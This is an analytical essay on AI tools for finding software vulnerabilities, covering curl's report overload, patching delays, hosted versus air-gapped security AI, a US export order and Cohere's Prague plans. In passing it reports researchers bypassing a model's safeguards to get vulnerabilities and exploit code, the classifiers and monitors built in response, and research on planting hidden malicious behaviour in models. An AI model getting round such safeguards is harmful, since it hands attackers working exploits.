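Bad AI reports helped drive curl to end its paid rewards for security reports, but they are no longer the main problem. In a post collected in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives*, Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026 and that the current challenge of "high volume, high quality" reports is much harder. A maintainer can reject nonsense quickly but has to read a correct report, even if it concerns a strange combination of settings that nobody uses. If the report counts as a vulnerability, it needs a fix, a CVE and a written advisory, and it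 may need several versions of the fix. For the October release, Stenberg prepared 55 separate patches for three older versions of curl, according to his email of 16 October.

curl has tried two remedies. It refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July, which Stenberg called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and worked on features again. No emergency came up, and no worried company bought a support contract.

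The second remedy has no end date. Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report Low and Medium flaws in its public issue tracker, and it keeps only High and Critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this a survival strategy. The policy lets volunteers help assess flaws and check that a fix hasn't missed a similar mistake in nearby code, though it doesn't reduce the work per report. It also gives attackers a little longer to use a flaw before users have the repaired version. Stenberg accepts this because the flaws are minor.

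If curl refused CVE identifiers to genuine vulnerabilities rated Low, which would be simpler, somebody else would issue them, because the CVE system has an appeals process.

The new policy seems to be helping. By late November, more than 200 people had contributed code to curl that year, a record, and many were fixing bugs from the public list with help from AI. Somebody still has to review what they send, which now takes more of Stenberg's time. The project limits each contributor to two open proposals at once.

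Free scanning looks less generous from the maintainers' side, because Anthropic pays for the computing but volunteers have to read the findings. In the first week of December, OSS Scanner sent curl another 25 findings, all of which it rated Low. The team already had 19 CVEs waiting for a release due on Wednesday 9 December, so it put off all 25 until after the release, according to Stenberg's email of 5 December.

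### Is repair now the bottleneck?

Anthropic's own figures are strong evidence that patching lags behind discovery. Of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had disclosed by 2 November, it knew of patches for 629, about 12%. The true share is presumably higher, since maintainers don't always tell the finder about a patch and some of the reports were new. But Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws, so the unpatched ones are unlikely to be mostly minor flaws like those it reported to curl. In August, Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to pay for patching. TNW (The Next Web, 2026) linked the money to its earlier report that patching could not keep pace with discovery.

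A patch protects people only once they install it. Unit 42 says that takes 55 days on average across the industry, and warns that attackers can use AI to find the flaw by studying the patch, without needing the newest model. Palo Alto Networks has an interest in stressing the delay, because it sells network filters that partly address it by blocking known attacks until the patch is installed. Stenberg has seen a milder version of this kind of patch analysis at curl. He writes that as soon as the project publishes a set of fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" searches them for omissions.

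curl's experience complicates the picture, though. The team confirmed the High-rated flaw within hours of Tong's report and shipped the repair 29 days later. Until 15 September, what kept curl's users exposed to it was that nobody had reported it. Most of the backlog is the other way round: the flaws are known, but Stenberg doubts that fixing many of them protects anyone, because the conditions for an attack would hardly ever arise in practice. A faster repair process would clear that list without making users much safer.

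So safety still depends on finding more flaws in projects like curl, where serious ones are rare and well hidden. In many of the 680 projects on Anthropic's list, serious flaws are already known but not yet fixed, and the limit there is repair. In both kinds of project, somebody first has to work out which findings matter, and OSS Scanner left nearly all of that work to curl's maintainers.

If a tool sent a company's own programmers 45 findings of which five mattered, they would be in the same position as curl's maintainers. Cohere Cyber would therefore have something to sell even if the leading models became better at finding flaws, provided that its analyzer ranks flaws well and writes repairs that people accept. There is some evidence that it can write such repairs, since three of AISLE's six June CVEs in curl were fixed with patches its system had generated. Stenberg wrote that a few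 of the patches proposed for OSS Scanner's November batch were almost exactly right, but that a person more often had to work out the fix. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open.

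## Who should control AI that finds vulnerabilities

Anthropic runs its strongest security models on computers it controls and chooses who may use them. Its main worry is that attackers will get the tools. Cohere and AISLE want customers to run AI security tools on their own computers, where no supplier can read the code or switch the tool off. Cohere worries mainly that defenders will lose access to these tools, and the best example supporting its position is a US government action in June 2026.

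### Why some customers won't send their code out

In *Your Security Shouldn't Depend on Someone Else's API*, published on 11 June, Vlček described three reasons that banks, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure give for refusing hosted security tools. Some consider their source code too valuable to send outside the organisation and suspect that a model maker would like to train on it. Others have compliance departments that won't let regulated data go to a third party. Air-gapped organisations can't reach a hosted model.

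He added that choosing a data centre in Europe doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Under laws such as the US CLOUD Act, a provider's home government may be able to demand data wherever the servers are.

He also argued that paying by the token distorts security work. As the bill grows, customers drop the least promising leads first, and he thinks the serious vulnerabilities are among them. An extra token costs almost nothing on a customer's own hardware once the customer has bought enough GPUs, but a bank with too few would still have to ration its searches by time instead of money.

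According to *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026), Cohere already sells customers its models with the software to run them. Some customers install both on disconnected systems, where Cohere has no remote access and cannot revoke the service.

### The June withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. That Friday the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

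The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had often done this for chip sales to China, but never so broadly for an AI model.

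Two days after the order, Vlček wrote in *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI* that "capability you don't control is capability you can lose". The immediate damage was probably small. The models were three days old, so few security teams could have come to depend on them, and LBC reported that Anthropic's other models kept working.

Vlček had predicted that powerful countries would get preferential access to leading models, and the events after the shutdown support him better than the shutdown itself does. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, but four days later it was still negotiating access for its other partners at home and abroad. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

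### How Snapshot works in an air-gapped network

AISLE's answer is Snapshot, a one-off code audit for a fixed fee. AISLE dates the announcement 10 June, two days before the order, so Snapshot was not a response to it. From AISLE's launch post and AISLE's *Find Your Vulnerabilities Before Mythos-Armed Attackers Do*, the product page, an audit goes roughly like this:

1. AISLE helps the customer's staff set up an analysis environment inside the network, along with a server for the AI models. An air-gapped site has to load the models beforehand, because it can't download them.
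2. Agents read the code, work out how an attacker might approach it, and pick targets.
3. For each target, a model writes a harness, which is a small program that feeds data to the code under test, and some starting inputs.
4. Ordinary software builds the code with extra checks for memory errors, then runs it on large numbers of altered inputs.
5. Agents sort the crashes, together with flaws found by reading the code, and rank them by their likely effect on the business.
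6. AISLE removes its software and the analysis environment. The customer keeps the findings.

Snapshot doesn't write repairs, which AISLE sells as part of its larger Enterprise product.

A Snapshot customer decides where the tool runs but doesn't get to keep it, which fits poorly with Vlček's argument that owning a model is better than renting one. Nobody outside could interrupt an air-gapped scan, but the customer needs AISLE to come back for the next one. Vlček also describes an arrangement in which the customer owns everything, including the models.

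AISLE offers four ways to run Snapshot, which give customers very different degrees of control. The last column is an inference from how each option works.

| Where Snapshot runs | Models | What outsiders could still cut off |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE's cloud service | Leading hosted models | The models and the service |
| The customer's account with a cloud provider | The customer's choice of leading and custom models | Hosted models and the cloud account |
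| The customer's own GPUs | Custom models that AISLE recommends | Updates and support |
| An air-gapped network | AISLE's fine-tuned security models | Updates and support |

Only the last two would have fully protected a customer in June. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions, so running them from a private Amazon account would not have helped.

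### What is lost without the strongest models

AISLE promised "no compromise on capability" in any setting, according to Help Net Security's *AISLE Snapshot keeps source code under enterprise control during vulnerability scanning*. That is hard to reconcile with the table, because cloud customers can use leading models that air-gapped customers can't. The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* noted that the launch announcement did not address whether Snapshot misses more vulnerabilities when run on a customer's premises.

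AISLE's product page cites 751 findings on the Berkeley tracker, against 278 for the runner-up, but doesn't break them down by model. AISLE may have found many of them with models that an air-gapped customer couldn't run, so the total doesn't show how well the product would work for that customer.

Vlček's case for small specialist models relies on IBM research. IBM's 20-billion-parameter security model ranked first at matching vulnerabilities and bug reports to the right type of weakness, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. But this classification task is easier than finding an unknown flaw in a large program, and both OpenAI models were old by June 2026. Vlček also cites internal benchmarks in which compact models matched leading ones at detection, but gives no details. In April, Fort was more cautious about what cheap models could do with AISLE's small scanner, though Snapshot is much more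 elaborate and may do much better.

How much a weaker model misses probably depends on the type of flaw. If a flaw crashes the program, heavy testing can make up for a weaker model. AISLE's product page gives an example that causes no crash. A file-reading function rejects any path containing "..", a common trick for climbing out of a permitted folder, but accepts a full path from the top of the disk. An outsider could use it to read files elsewhere on the machine. Finding that flaw requires understanding what the function is supposed to prevent, and a weaker model would be the greatest disadvantage with flaws like this.

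AISLE could compare its air-gapped models with the best hosted ones without using any customer's data. It could run Snapshot on the same open-source code twice, once with each set of models.

### Ten times cheaper than Mythos?

AISLE launched Snapshot claiming "approximately 10 times greater cost efficiency" than frontier models such as Mythos, and the product page still advertises "10x". Neither explains what AISLE compared. The Next Web pointed out that nobody had independently verified the figure and that Mythos was not on general sale.

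The closest support for the tenfold cost claim is Vlček's post of 11 June, where he wrote that AISLE's compact models matched leading ones "at roughly 10 times the speed". Faster models often cost less to run, so the speed and cost figures may come from the same benchmark, but they measure different things. Fort's comparison of AISLE and Mythos on FreeBSD gives no costs.

Token prices alone could easily produce a tenfold gap. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest model in Fort's April test, cost $0.11 per million, about 1/227 of the Mythos input price. A system built on it could process about 23 times as many input tokens as Mythos and still cost a tenth as much. AISLE hasn't said that Snapshot uses this model, so the calculation only shows that the claim is plausible.

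A buyer would need to know the cost per real vulnerability, which depends on how many flaws each system finds, how serious they are, and how much staff time goes into checking them. An air-gapped customer pays for GPUs instead of tokens, and AISLE's fixed fee may not cover those. Until AISLE publishes the comparison, the "ten times" figure is best treated as advertising for cheaper models.

### The case for keeping control with the maker

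A tool that finds flaws for defenders can find the same flaws for attackers. Anthropic therefore released Mythos Preview in April only through Project Glasswing, a programme for companies and open-source developers responsible for important software. It wanted them to start securing their systems before similar models became widely available. CyberScoop reported that the programme began with about 50 partners and later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company also offered trusted security teams, on request, the tools it had built for the partners.

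Partners may use the model only for cybersecurity. *Project Glasswing*, an online digest of Anthropic's technical documentation, says that automated monitors look for misuse but don't block these trusted users. Anthropic was stricter with Fable 5, which anyone could use. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, analysed patterns of use afterwards, and ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests as they arrive. It set the classifiers to block some harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would be more likely to reach something harmless than something dangerous.

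The response to Amazon's report shows the advantage of hosting a model. Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier covered every user when the model returned, although it also interrupted ordinary coding more often. The supplier of an air-gapped tool would have to send each customer an update, and a customer who wanted to misuse the tool could decline to install the update.

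This protection requires the supplier to see what its users are doing. As Vlček pointed out, Fable 5's terms required Anthropic to retain prompts and outputs for safety monitoring, even when customers used the model through Amazon's cloud. A bank's prompts could include its source code and details of its defences. Anthropic therefore needs to see some of the data these customers most want to hide, and better contract terms can't entirely remove that conflict.

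With Snapshot, AISLE knows who the customer is, helps install the software and removes it afterwards, which gives AISLE more control than Cohere has over a model it has permanently handed over. But AISLE may not know what code the customer scans or what the customer does with the results. A government agency, for example, could scan widely used software and keep the zero-days for its own attacks. AISLE's 60-day disclosure timeline doesn't cover flaws that AISLE never learns about. There is no sign that any customer has done this, though it would be hard for an outsider to detect.

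### Are the limits worth having?

The first reply from AISLE's side is that finding flaws mainly helps defence. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, published five days after the US order, Fort distinguishes finding a flaw from combining several into a working attack. He says AISLE does only the first, and that each repaired flaw leaves attackers one fewer to use.

That is a good argument for flaws that somebody repairs, but until they are repaired, a list of unknown flaws also helps attackers. Fort quotes Anthropic's description of exploit-writing as "a mostly mechanical process" to make Mythos seem less remarkable. This weakens his own distinction, because if exploits are mechanical to write, finding the flaw is most of the work. The distinction has also become less clear at AISLE, which in October listed "proof of exploitability" among the features it was rolling out.

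The second reply is that attackers already have capable models, so restricting access mostly hurts defenders. Anthropic's own tests give this some support. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese family of open-weight models, found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the attack code. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA, which would sell many of the chips to run open models, makes the wider case for building defences on them instead of "a few opaque systems".

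But those tests covered one report, and Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any of Mythos's special abilities. It still considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. We can't infer much about who can find hard flaws from the fact that anyone can find easy ones.

AISLE's founders spent the spring arguing that the system matters more than the model. If they are right, an attacker with an open-weight model lacks the most valuable part, which AISLE installs for its customers. That makes it hard for AISLE to also claim that handing out the system adds little to what attackers can already do.

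The argument for limiting access to a model that finds vulnerabilities is strongest while the model is well ahead of anything attackers can download, a lead that lasts months rather than years. The argument is much weaker for audits sold to known banks and hospitals, which have good reason to fix the vulnerabilities found. It is harder to decide whether to allow sales to military and intelligence customers, and Cohere sells to governments.

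### How sovereign is Cohere's offer?

Nolan notes that "sovereign AI" has no settled definition. Gomez told her that it requires a country or company to "fully control" its AI, from data centres and chips to models, but he conceded that most countries can't own every layer and will need partners. For a customer outside Canada, Cohere would be one of those partners, but still a foreign company.

In April, a source told BetaKit that Cohere would remain majority Canadian-owned and controlled and keep its intellectual property in Canada (*Cohere to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*). The Canadian government has since agreed to take a stake. Under the September agreement with Aleph Alpha, the combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Germany's Schwarz Group is helping to finance the company,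 and the partners plan to offer its AI on Schwarz's cloud service, STACKIT. This gives European customers a supplier with German money, staff and servers, but probably not one under German control.

The American connections are weaker but still matter. AISLE's early investors included Jeff Dean of Google and Aparna Chennapragada of Microsoft, according to FinTech Global's *AISLE emerges from stealth with AI-native cyber platform*. They invested their own money as angel investors, so this doesn't imply that Google or Microsoft had any say. Second Front Systems (2025) announced a partnership to deliver Cohere's models to the US Department of Defense and allied agencies, which makes the US government a customer but not an owner.

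The San Francisco office probably creates the bigger legal risk. American export rules can apply to technology developed in the United States, and the June order covered foreign nationals inside the country as well as abroad. Sobhan reports that it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. A similar order against work done in AISLE's San Francisco office could stop colleagues in Prague from using it. It isn't public how much of the analyzer AISLE developed there, and nothing suggests that such an order is coming. Still, the June order followed a report that a model had identified vulnerabilities, which is AISLE's entire business.

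Canada and the European Union also have export controls, so a supplier without any American ties would still be subject to government rules. Fort acknowledged in June that governments "may still regulate software, models, and services". He claimed only that no provider can switch off a system that the customer owns and runs on its own premises.

If Cohere installs a tool permanently in an air-gapped network, no government can turn it off remotely or make Cohere hand over code it doesn't have. A government could still block updates and support, and without them the tool would soon fall behind attackers' tools. The customer also has to trust the model it has installed. In July AISLE published research on how easily someone can plant hidden malicious behaviour in a model. Keeping such a model on the customer's premises wouldn't make it safe.

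### Who may buy it

Neither Cohere nor AISLE appears to have published rules on who may buy or use Snapshot or the division's other tools. AISLE markets Snapshot to "regulated and security-sensitive enterprises" and asks interested companies to contact it, so it may screen buyers privately. Cohere hasn't said whether it would refuse particular governments, or whether a customer could use the tools on someone else's software.

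Cohere could address part of the misuse problem without seeing any customer's code by writing contracts that require customers to report the flaws they find in other people's software to the maintainers. In an air-gapped network, though, Cohere would mostly have to trust that customers had done so.

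## What Prague is meant to become

On 13 November, Cohere wrote that it "plans to make a substantial long-term investment in Prague" to expand AISLE's existing presence there and make the city Cohere's "global center for AI cybersecurity and autonomous security systems". Cohere's October announcement, published when the purchase was still a proposal, contained the same sentence word for word, so the promise was no more specific after the deal closed.

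### What Cohere hasn't specified

Cohere's statement that it "plans" a "substantial" investment doesn't include a sum, a number of jobs or a date. The investment could mean another floor of desks or a laboratory with several hundred people, and Cohere could reduce it later without breaking a promise.

It is also unclear how many of AISLE's roughly 50 employees work in Prague now, as no figure is public. In October 2025 CzechTrade called AISLE a Prague start-up but said its staff were in the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and Poland. It presumably left out the Czech Republic because it took the Prague staff for granted. If 25 people work in Prague now, hiring ten more would increase the staff there by 40%. Cohere could fairly call that an expansion, but 35 people would hardly make Prague a global centre.

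Whether Prague will have any part in training Cohere's core models is also unclear. Cohere's sentence covers security systems, not general model development. Fort's new job spans both, but Cohere hasn't said where he and his researchers will work. The computing can happen in a data centre anywhere, so Prague's role depends on where the people who design the training work. If Fort's group writes its security training tasks in Prague, the city will have some influence on Cohere's models without being a centre for building them.

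Some Czech coverage makes the plan sound bigger than this. According to the page title of Mareš's November interview, which doesn't mention security, Vlček wants to turn Prague into a top centre for AI. In October Brejlová wrote that Prague was to be the company's European base. Cohere promises neither in its own announcements. Berlin better fits the description of a European base, since it is the combined company's second headquarters.

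### The first signs in job adverts

Job adverts don't yet show an expansion. A pre-deal listing on the University of Toronto's start-up job board gives Cohere's offices as Toronto, London, New York, San Francisco, Montreal, Paris, Berlin and Seoul, "with more opening soon". Prague isn't among them, so anything Cohere builds there will start from AISLE's office.

AISLE was already hiring in Prague before the sale. Its *AI Engineer* advert offered a mid-level job there, designing AI workflows and measuring their performance. *Wild Card*, a more open-ended advert, invited people with an excellent track record to apply if they could contribute to AI and security research, the repair of vulnerabilities or the company's culture. AISLE would probably have grown in Prague without Cohere, so the first few new jobs there will be weak evidence of what the purchase added.

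The Czech reports on the completed purchase don't mention a new building or a hiring target. That isn't a bad sign after three weeks, since a company that has just taken on 50 people has contracts and payroll to sort out first.

### Vlček's case for the city

Brejlová reported that Vlček, in his LinkedIn notice, singled out Prague for its strong concentration of technical talent and said he was especially pleased about what the deal meant for Czech technology. A good deal of history supports his claim about talent, though he would be expected to say such things, having just sold a company with a Prague office to a buyer that promised to enlarge it.

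Much of that history is Avast's. Pavel Baudiš and Eduard Kučera founded the company in Prague in 1988, and in 2016 it bought AVG, a rival that had started in Brno, for $1.3 billion. By the time of its own merger, Avast had more than 400 million users. An antivirus company of that size needs people who can take malicious programs apart and train software to recognise them among millions of harmless files. Both skills are close to what AISLE does. Two of AISLE's three founders, Vlček and Baloo, had worked together at Avast.

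The universities are the other source, and they have close links with the security companies. Michal Pěchouček, the rector of the Czech Technical University (CTU) in Prague, is an AI researcher and a former chief technology officer of Avast. In July CTU (2026) announced that, at Pěchouček's invitation, Ondřej Vaněk would head its AI work. Vaněk co-founded the AI company Blindspot Solutions. People have also moved from AISLE to the university. Michael Bátrla led AISLE's AI governance programme, which was one of the first in the country to gain certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (according to Aspen Institute CE's *Michael Bátrla*). He then became CTU's first chief information security officer.

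On a smaller scale, AISLE and prg.ai, an organisation that promotes AI in Prague, held a meeting with the American security expert Bruce Schneier. The invitation, *prg.ai x AISLE meetup*, described it as a conversation about AI and trust.

None of this measures how much talent is concentrated in Prague. Vlček's notice, as Brejlová reported it, gave no figures, and the people there who can do AISLE's kind of work would be hard to count. There are probably few of them, because the work requires knowledge of both AI models and low-level software flaws. Some of this expertise came from abroad. Fort, for example, earned his doctorate at Stanford and worked at several foreign AI companies before AISLE. A strong centre in Prague could give researchers like him a reason to come back, which may be a better argument for the investment than the talent already there.

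Vaněk has been blunter than Vlček about what Prague lacks. He said the university needs access to AI, the skill to use it and the money to run it, and that without these "we will fade away and cease to be relevant". Cohere could help by paying for joint research or giving students access to its computers, but it could also make things worse by hiring the people the university needs as teachers. Cohere hasn't announced a partnership with a Czech university as part of the Prague plan.

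### The right to assign CVEs

Before the sale, AISLE had gained two roles with ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. One is the right to assign CVE identifiers.

The CVE programme divides this work among many organisations. Numbering authorities assign the identifiers, each within its own area, and a smaller number of bodies called roots recruit and supervise the authorities. ENISA is a root, and in August it had 20 authorities under it, according to CyberScoop's *NATO and an AI startup can now name and track software vulnerabilities*. ENISA had recruited 12 of them, and eight had moved over from MITRE, the American non-profit that has run the programme day to day for more than 20 years.

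AISLE gained the authority to assign identifiers to software flaws in two steps. On 22 July, AISLE (2026) announced that it could do this for its own products, a modest power that mainly helps its customers. On 6 August, ENISA (2026) announced that AISLE had joined its group, together with NATO's communications agency. AISLE (2026) announced the more important step on 26 August, when it said it could also assign identifiers to flaws its researchers find in other people's software.

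AISLE can use this wider right only for software that no other authority covers more specifically. If a project has its own numbering authority, that authority still decides. AISLE must also follow the rules of coordinated disclosure, which means working with the software's makers before publishing. Where the right applies, it saves the time AISLE used to spend waiting for a third party. Many of the projects it applies to are likely to be small, with few people who could dispute a finding, so the worry about AISLE confirming its own discoveries is greatest for these projects.

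Sedlák notes in *Vlčkův AI startup Aisle má další zářez* that few Czech companies can assign CVEs, and gives the example of 2N Telekomunikace, a smart intercom maker that assigns them for flaws in its own products. The status is still closer to an authorisation than an award, and companies such as Microsoft, Google and Red Hat also have it.

ENISA had its own reasons for recruiting. The CVE programme depends on American government money and nearly shut down in April 2025, before the government extended its contract by 11 months at the last minute. Hans de Vries, ENISA's chief cybersecurity and operations officer, said the effect of frontier models on finding vulnerabilities had shown the need for stronger infrastructure. A company with an EU office that reports hundreds of flaws a year was an obvious candidate.

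### Helping to secure the EU's reporting platform

The other role concerns a more sensitive system. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* explains that since 11 September 2026 they have had to do so through a single online system run by ENISA.

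A manufacturer must send a first report within 24 hours of learning of such a problem and a fuller one within 72 hours. The reports go to a national computer security incident response team, or CSIRT. According to the European Commission, that team must pass them on without delay to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available. In exceptional cases it may hold a report back on security grounds.

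The platform collects information on flaws that criminals or foreign governments are exploiting, including some that nobody has fixed yet. An intruder who could read this information would learn which products are open to attack and how much the defenders know.

Brejlová reported in *Vlčkův startup Aisle jde do evropské kybernetické infrastruktury* that AISLE announced a partnership with ENISA in September to help secure the platform. She didn't describe the tasks in detail, but they probably include searching the platform's own code for vulnerabilities. Vlček called the project an important milestone because AISLE does the work with private AI models on site, so no sensitive code or data leaves the customer's systems. The project gives him a strong reference for selling the same arrangement to banks and ministries.

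AISLE neither built the platform nor runs it. Uni Systems (2025), an IT company, announced last December that ENISA had chosen it to build the system. ENISA's tender notice, *Implementation of the Single Reporting Platform*, set a maximum budget of €11 million over four years for that job. AISLE's earnings can't be inferred from this figure, and Brejlová's report doesn't give them.

Both roles began while AISLE was independent, but Cohere, a Canadian company, now owns it. As an EU agency, ENISA might reasonably ask who at Cohere can see what AISLE finds in the platform, and whether the people doing the work will stay in Prague. ENISA already knew that AISLE had foreign ties through its San Francisco office, and running models on ENISA's own machines makes the owner's nationality matter less from day to day.

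### Selling after a year

GlobeNewswire's *Latest News and Press Releases* dates AISLE's public debut to 16 October 2025, one day short of a year before Cohere announced the letter of intent.

Czech reactions to the sale were mostly approving. Brejlová's October headline described Vlček as back in the world cybersecurity league, and her November headline stressed the important role Prague would play in the company. Mareš came closest to voicing regret when he remarked that AISLE didn't become a unicorn. No prominent Czech critic seems to have attacked the sale, so the doubts that follow are questions raised by the deal itself.

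AISLE might have become a large Czech company if its founders had waited, since it had the publicity and the technical results. But it was never purely Czech, with staff in several countries and American investors, and Vlček says a larger company lets him do more.

Executives in Toronto or Berlin may decide what happens in Prague, and two of Cohere's backers, the Canadian government and Germany's Schwarz Group, have reason to want jobs in their own countries. No comparable Czech investor has come forward. If Cohere had to cut costs, the Prague office's future would depend largely on Vlček's influence and on how much money the division was making. Vlček runs all of Cohere Cyber, which gives him more authority than the head of a branch office usually has, but Prague could lose that protection if he left.

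### What happened to Avast

Avast is the obvious precedent. The American company NortonLifeLock agreed in 2021 to buy it for more than $8 billion and completed the deal in September 2022. The combined group, Gen Digital, kept Prague as a headquarters alongside Tempe, Arizona, but the two most powerful posts went to NortonLifeLock's chief executive and finance chief, who kept their roles. Vlček became president.

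The companies had said they expected to save about $280 million a year, and Gen restructured and cut jobs after the merger. The savings figure covers the whole group, so it doesn't show how many jobs or functions Prague lost. Without that number, Avast's experience can't be used to predict what will happen to AISLE's staff, though it is a reason for caution about titles such as "headquarters" or "global center".

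The two deals also differ in ways that mostly favour AISLE's employees. NortonLifeLock and Avast both sold antivirus software to households, so the merged group had many duplicate departments it could close to save money. Cohere had no comparable security business. It bought AISLE for skills it lacked, so it would gain little by dismissing the people who have them. Any overlap with cubic's code reviewers is probably small.

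Avast's staff had one advantage because the company's shares traded in London, and British takeover rules require a bidder to publish its intentions for the target's employees and headquarters. AISLE was private, so its staff and the city have only Cohere's one sentence to rely on.

The American network company Cisco's 2013 purchase of Cognitive Security may be a closer match. Cognitive Security was a small Prague firm that had grown out of research at CTU and used AI to detect network intruders. Like Cohere, Cisco bought a research team for its skills, and it kept that team in Prague. This is only one case, but it shows that a foreign buyer can have good reasons to leave such a team where it is.

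Events after the Avast merger also give some support to Vlček's claim about Czech technology. Two senior people from Avast later founded AISLE, and AISLE's employees, who share in the proceeds of its sale, could start companies too. That would be good for the Czech technology sector but awkward for Cohere, whose Prague centre depends on those employees staying.
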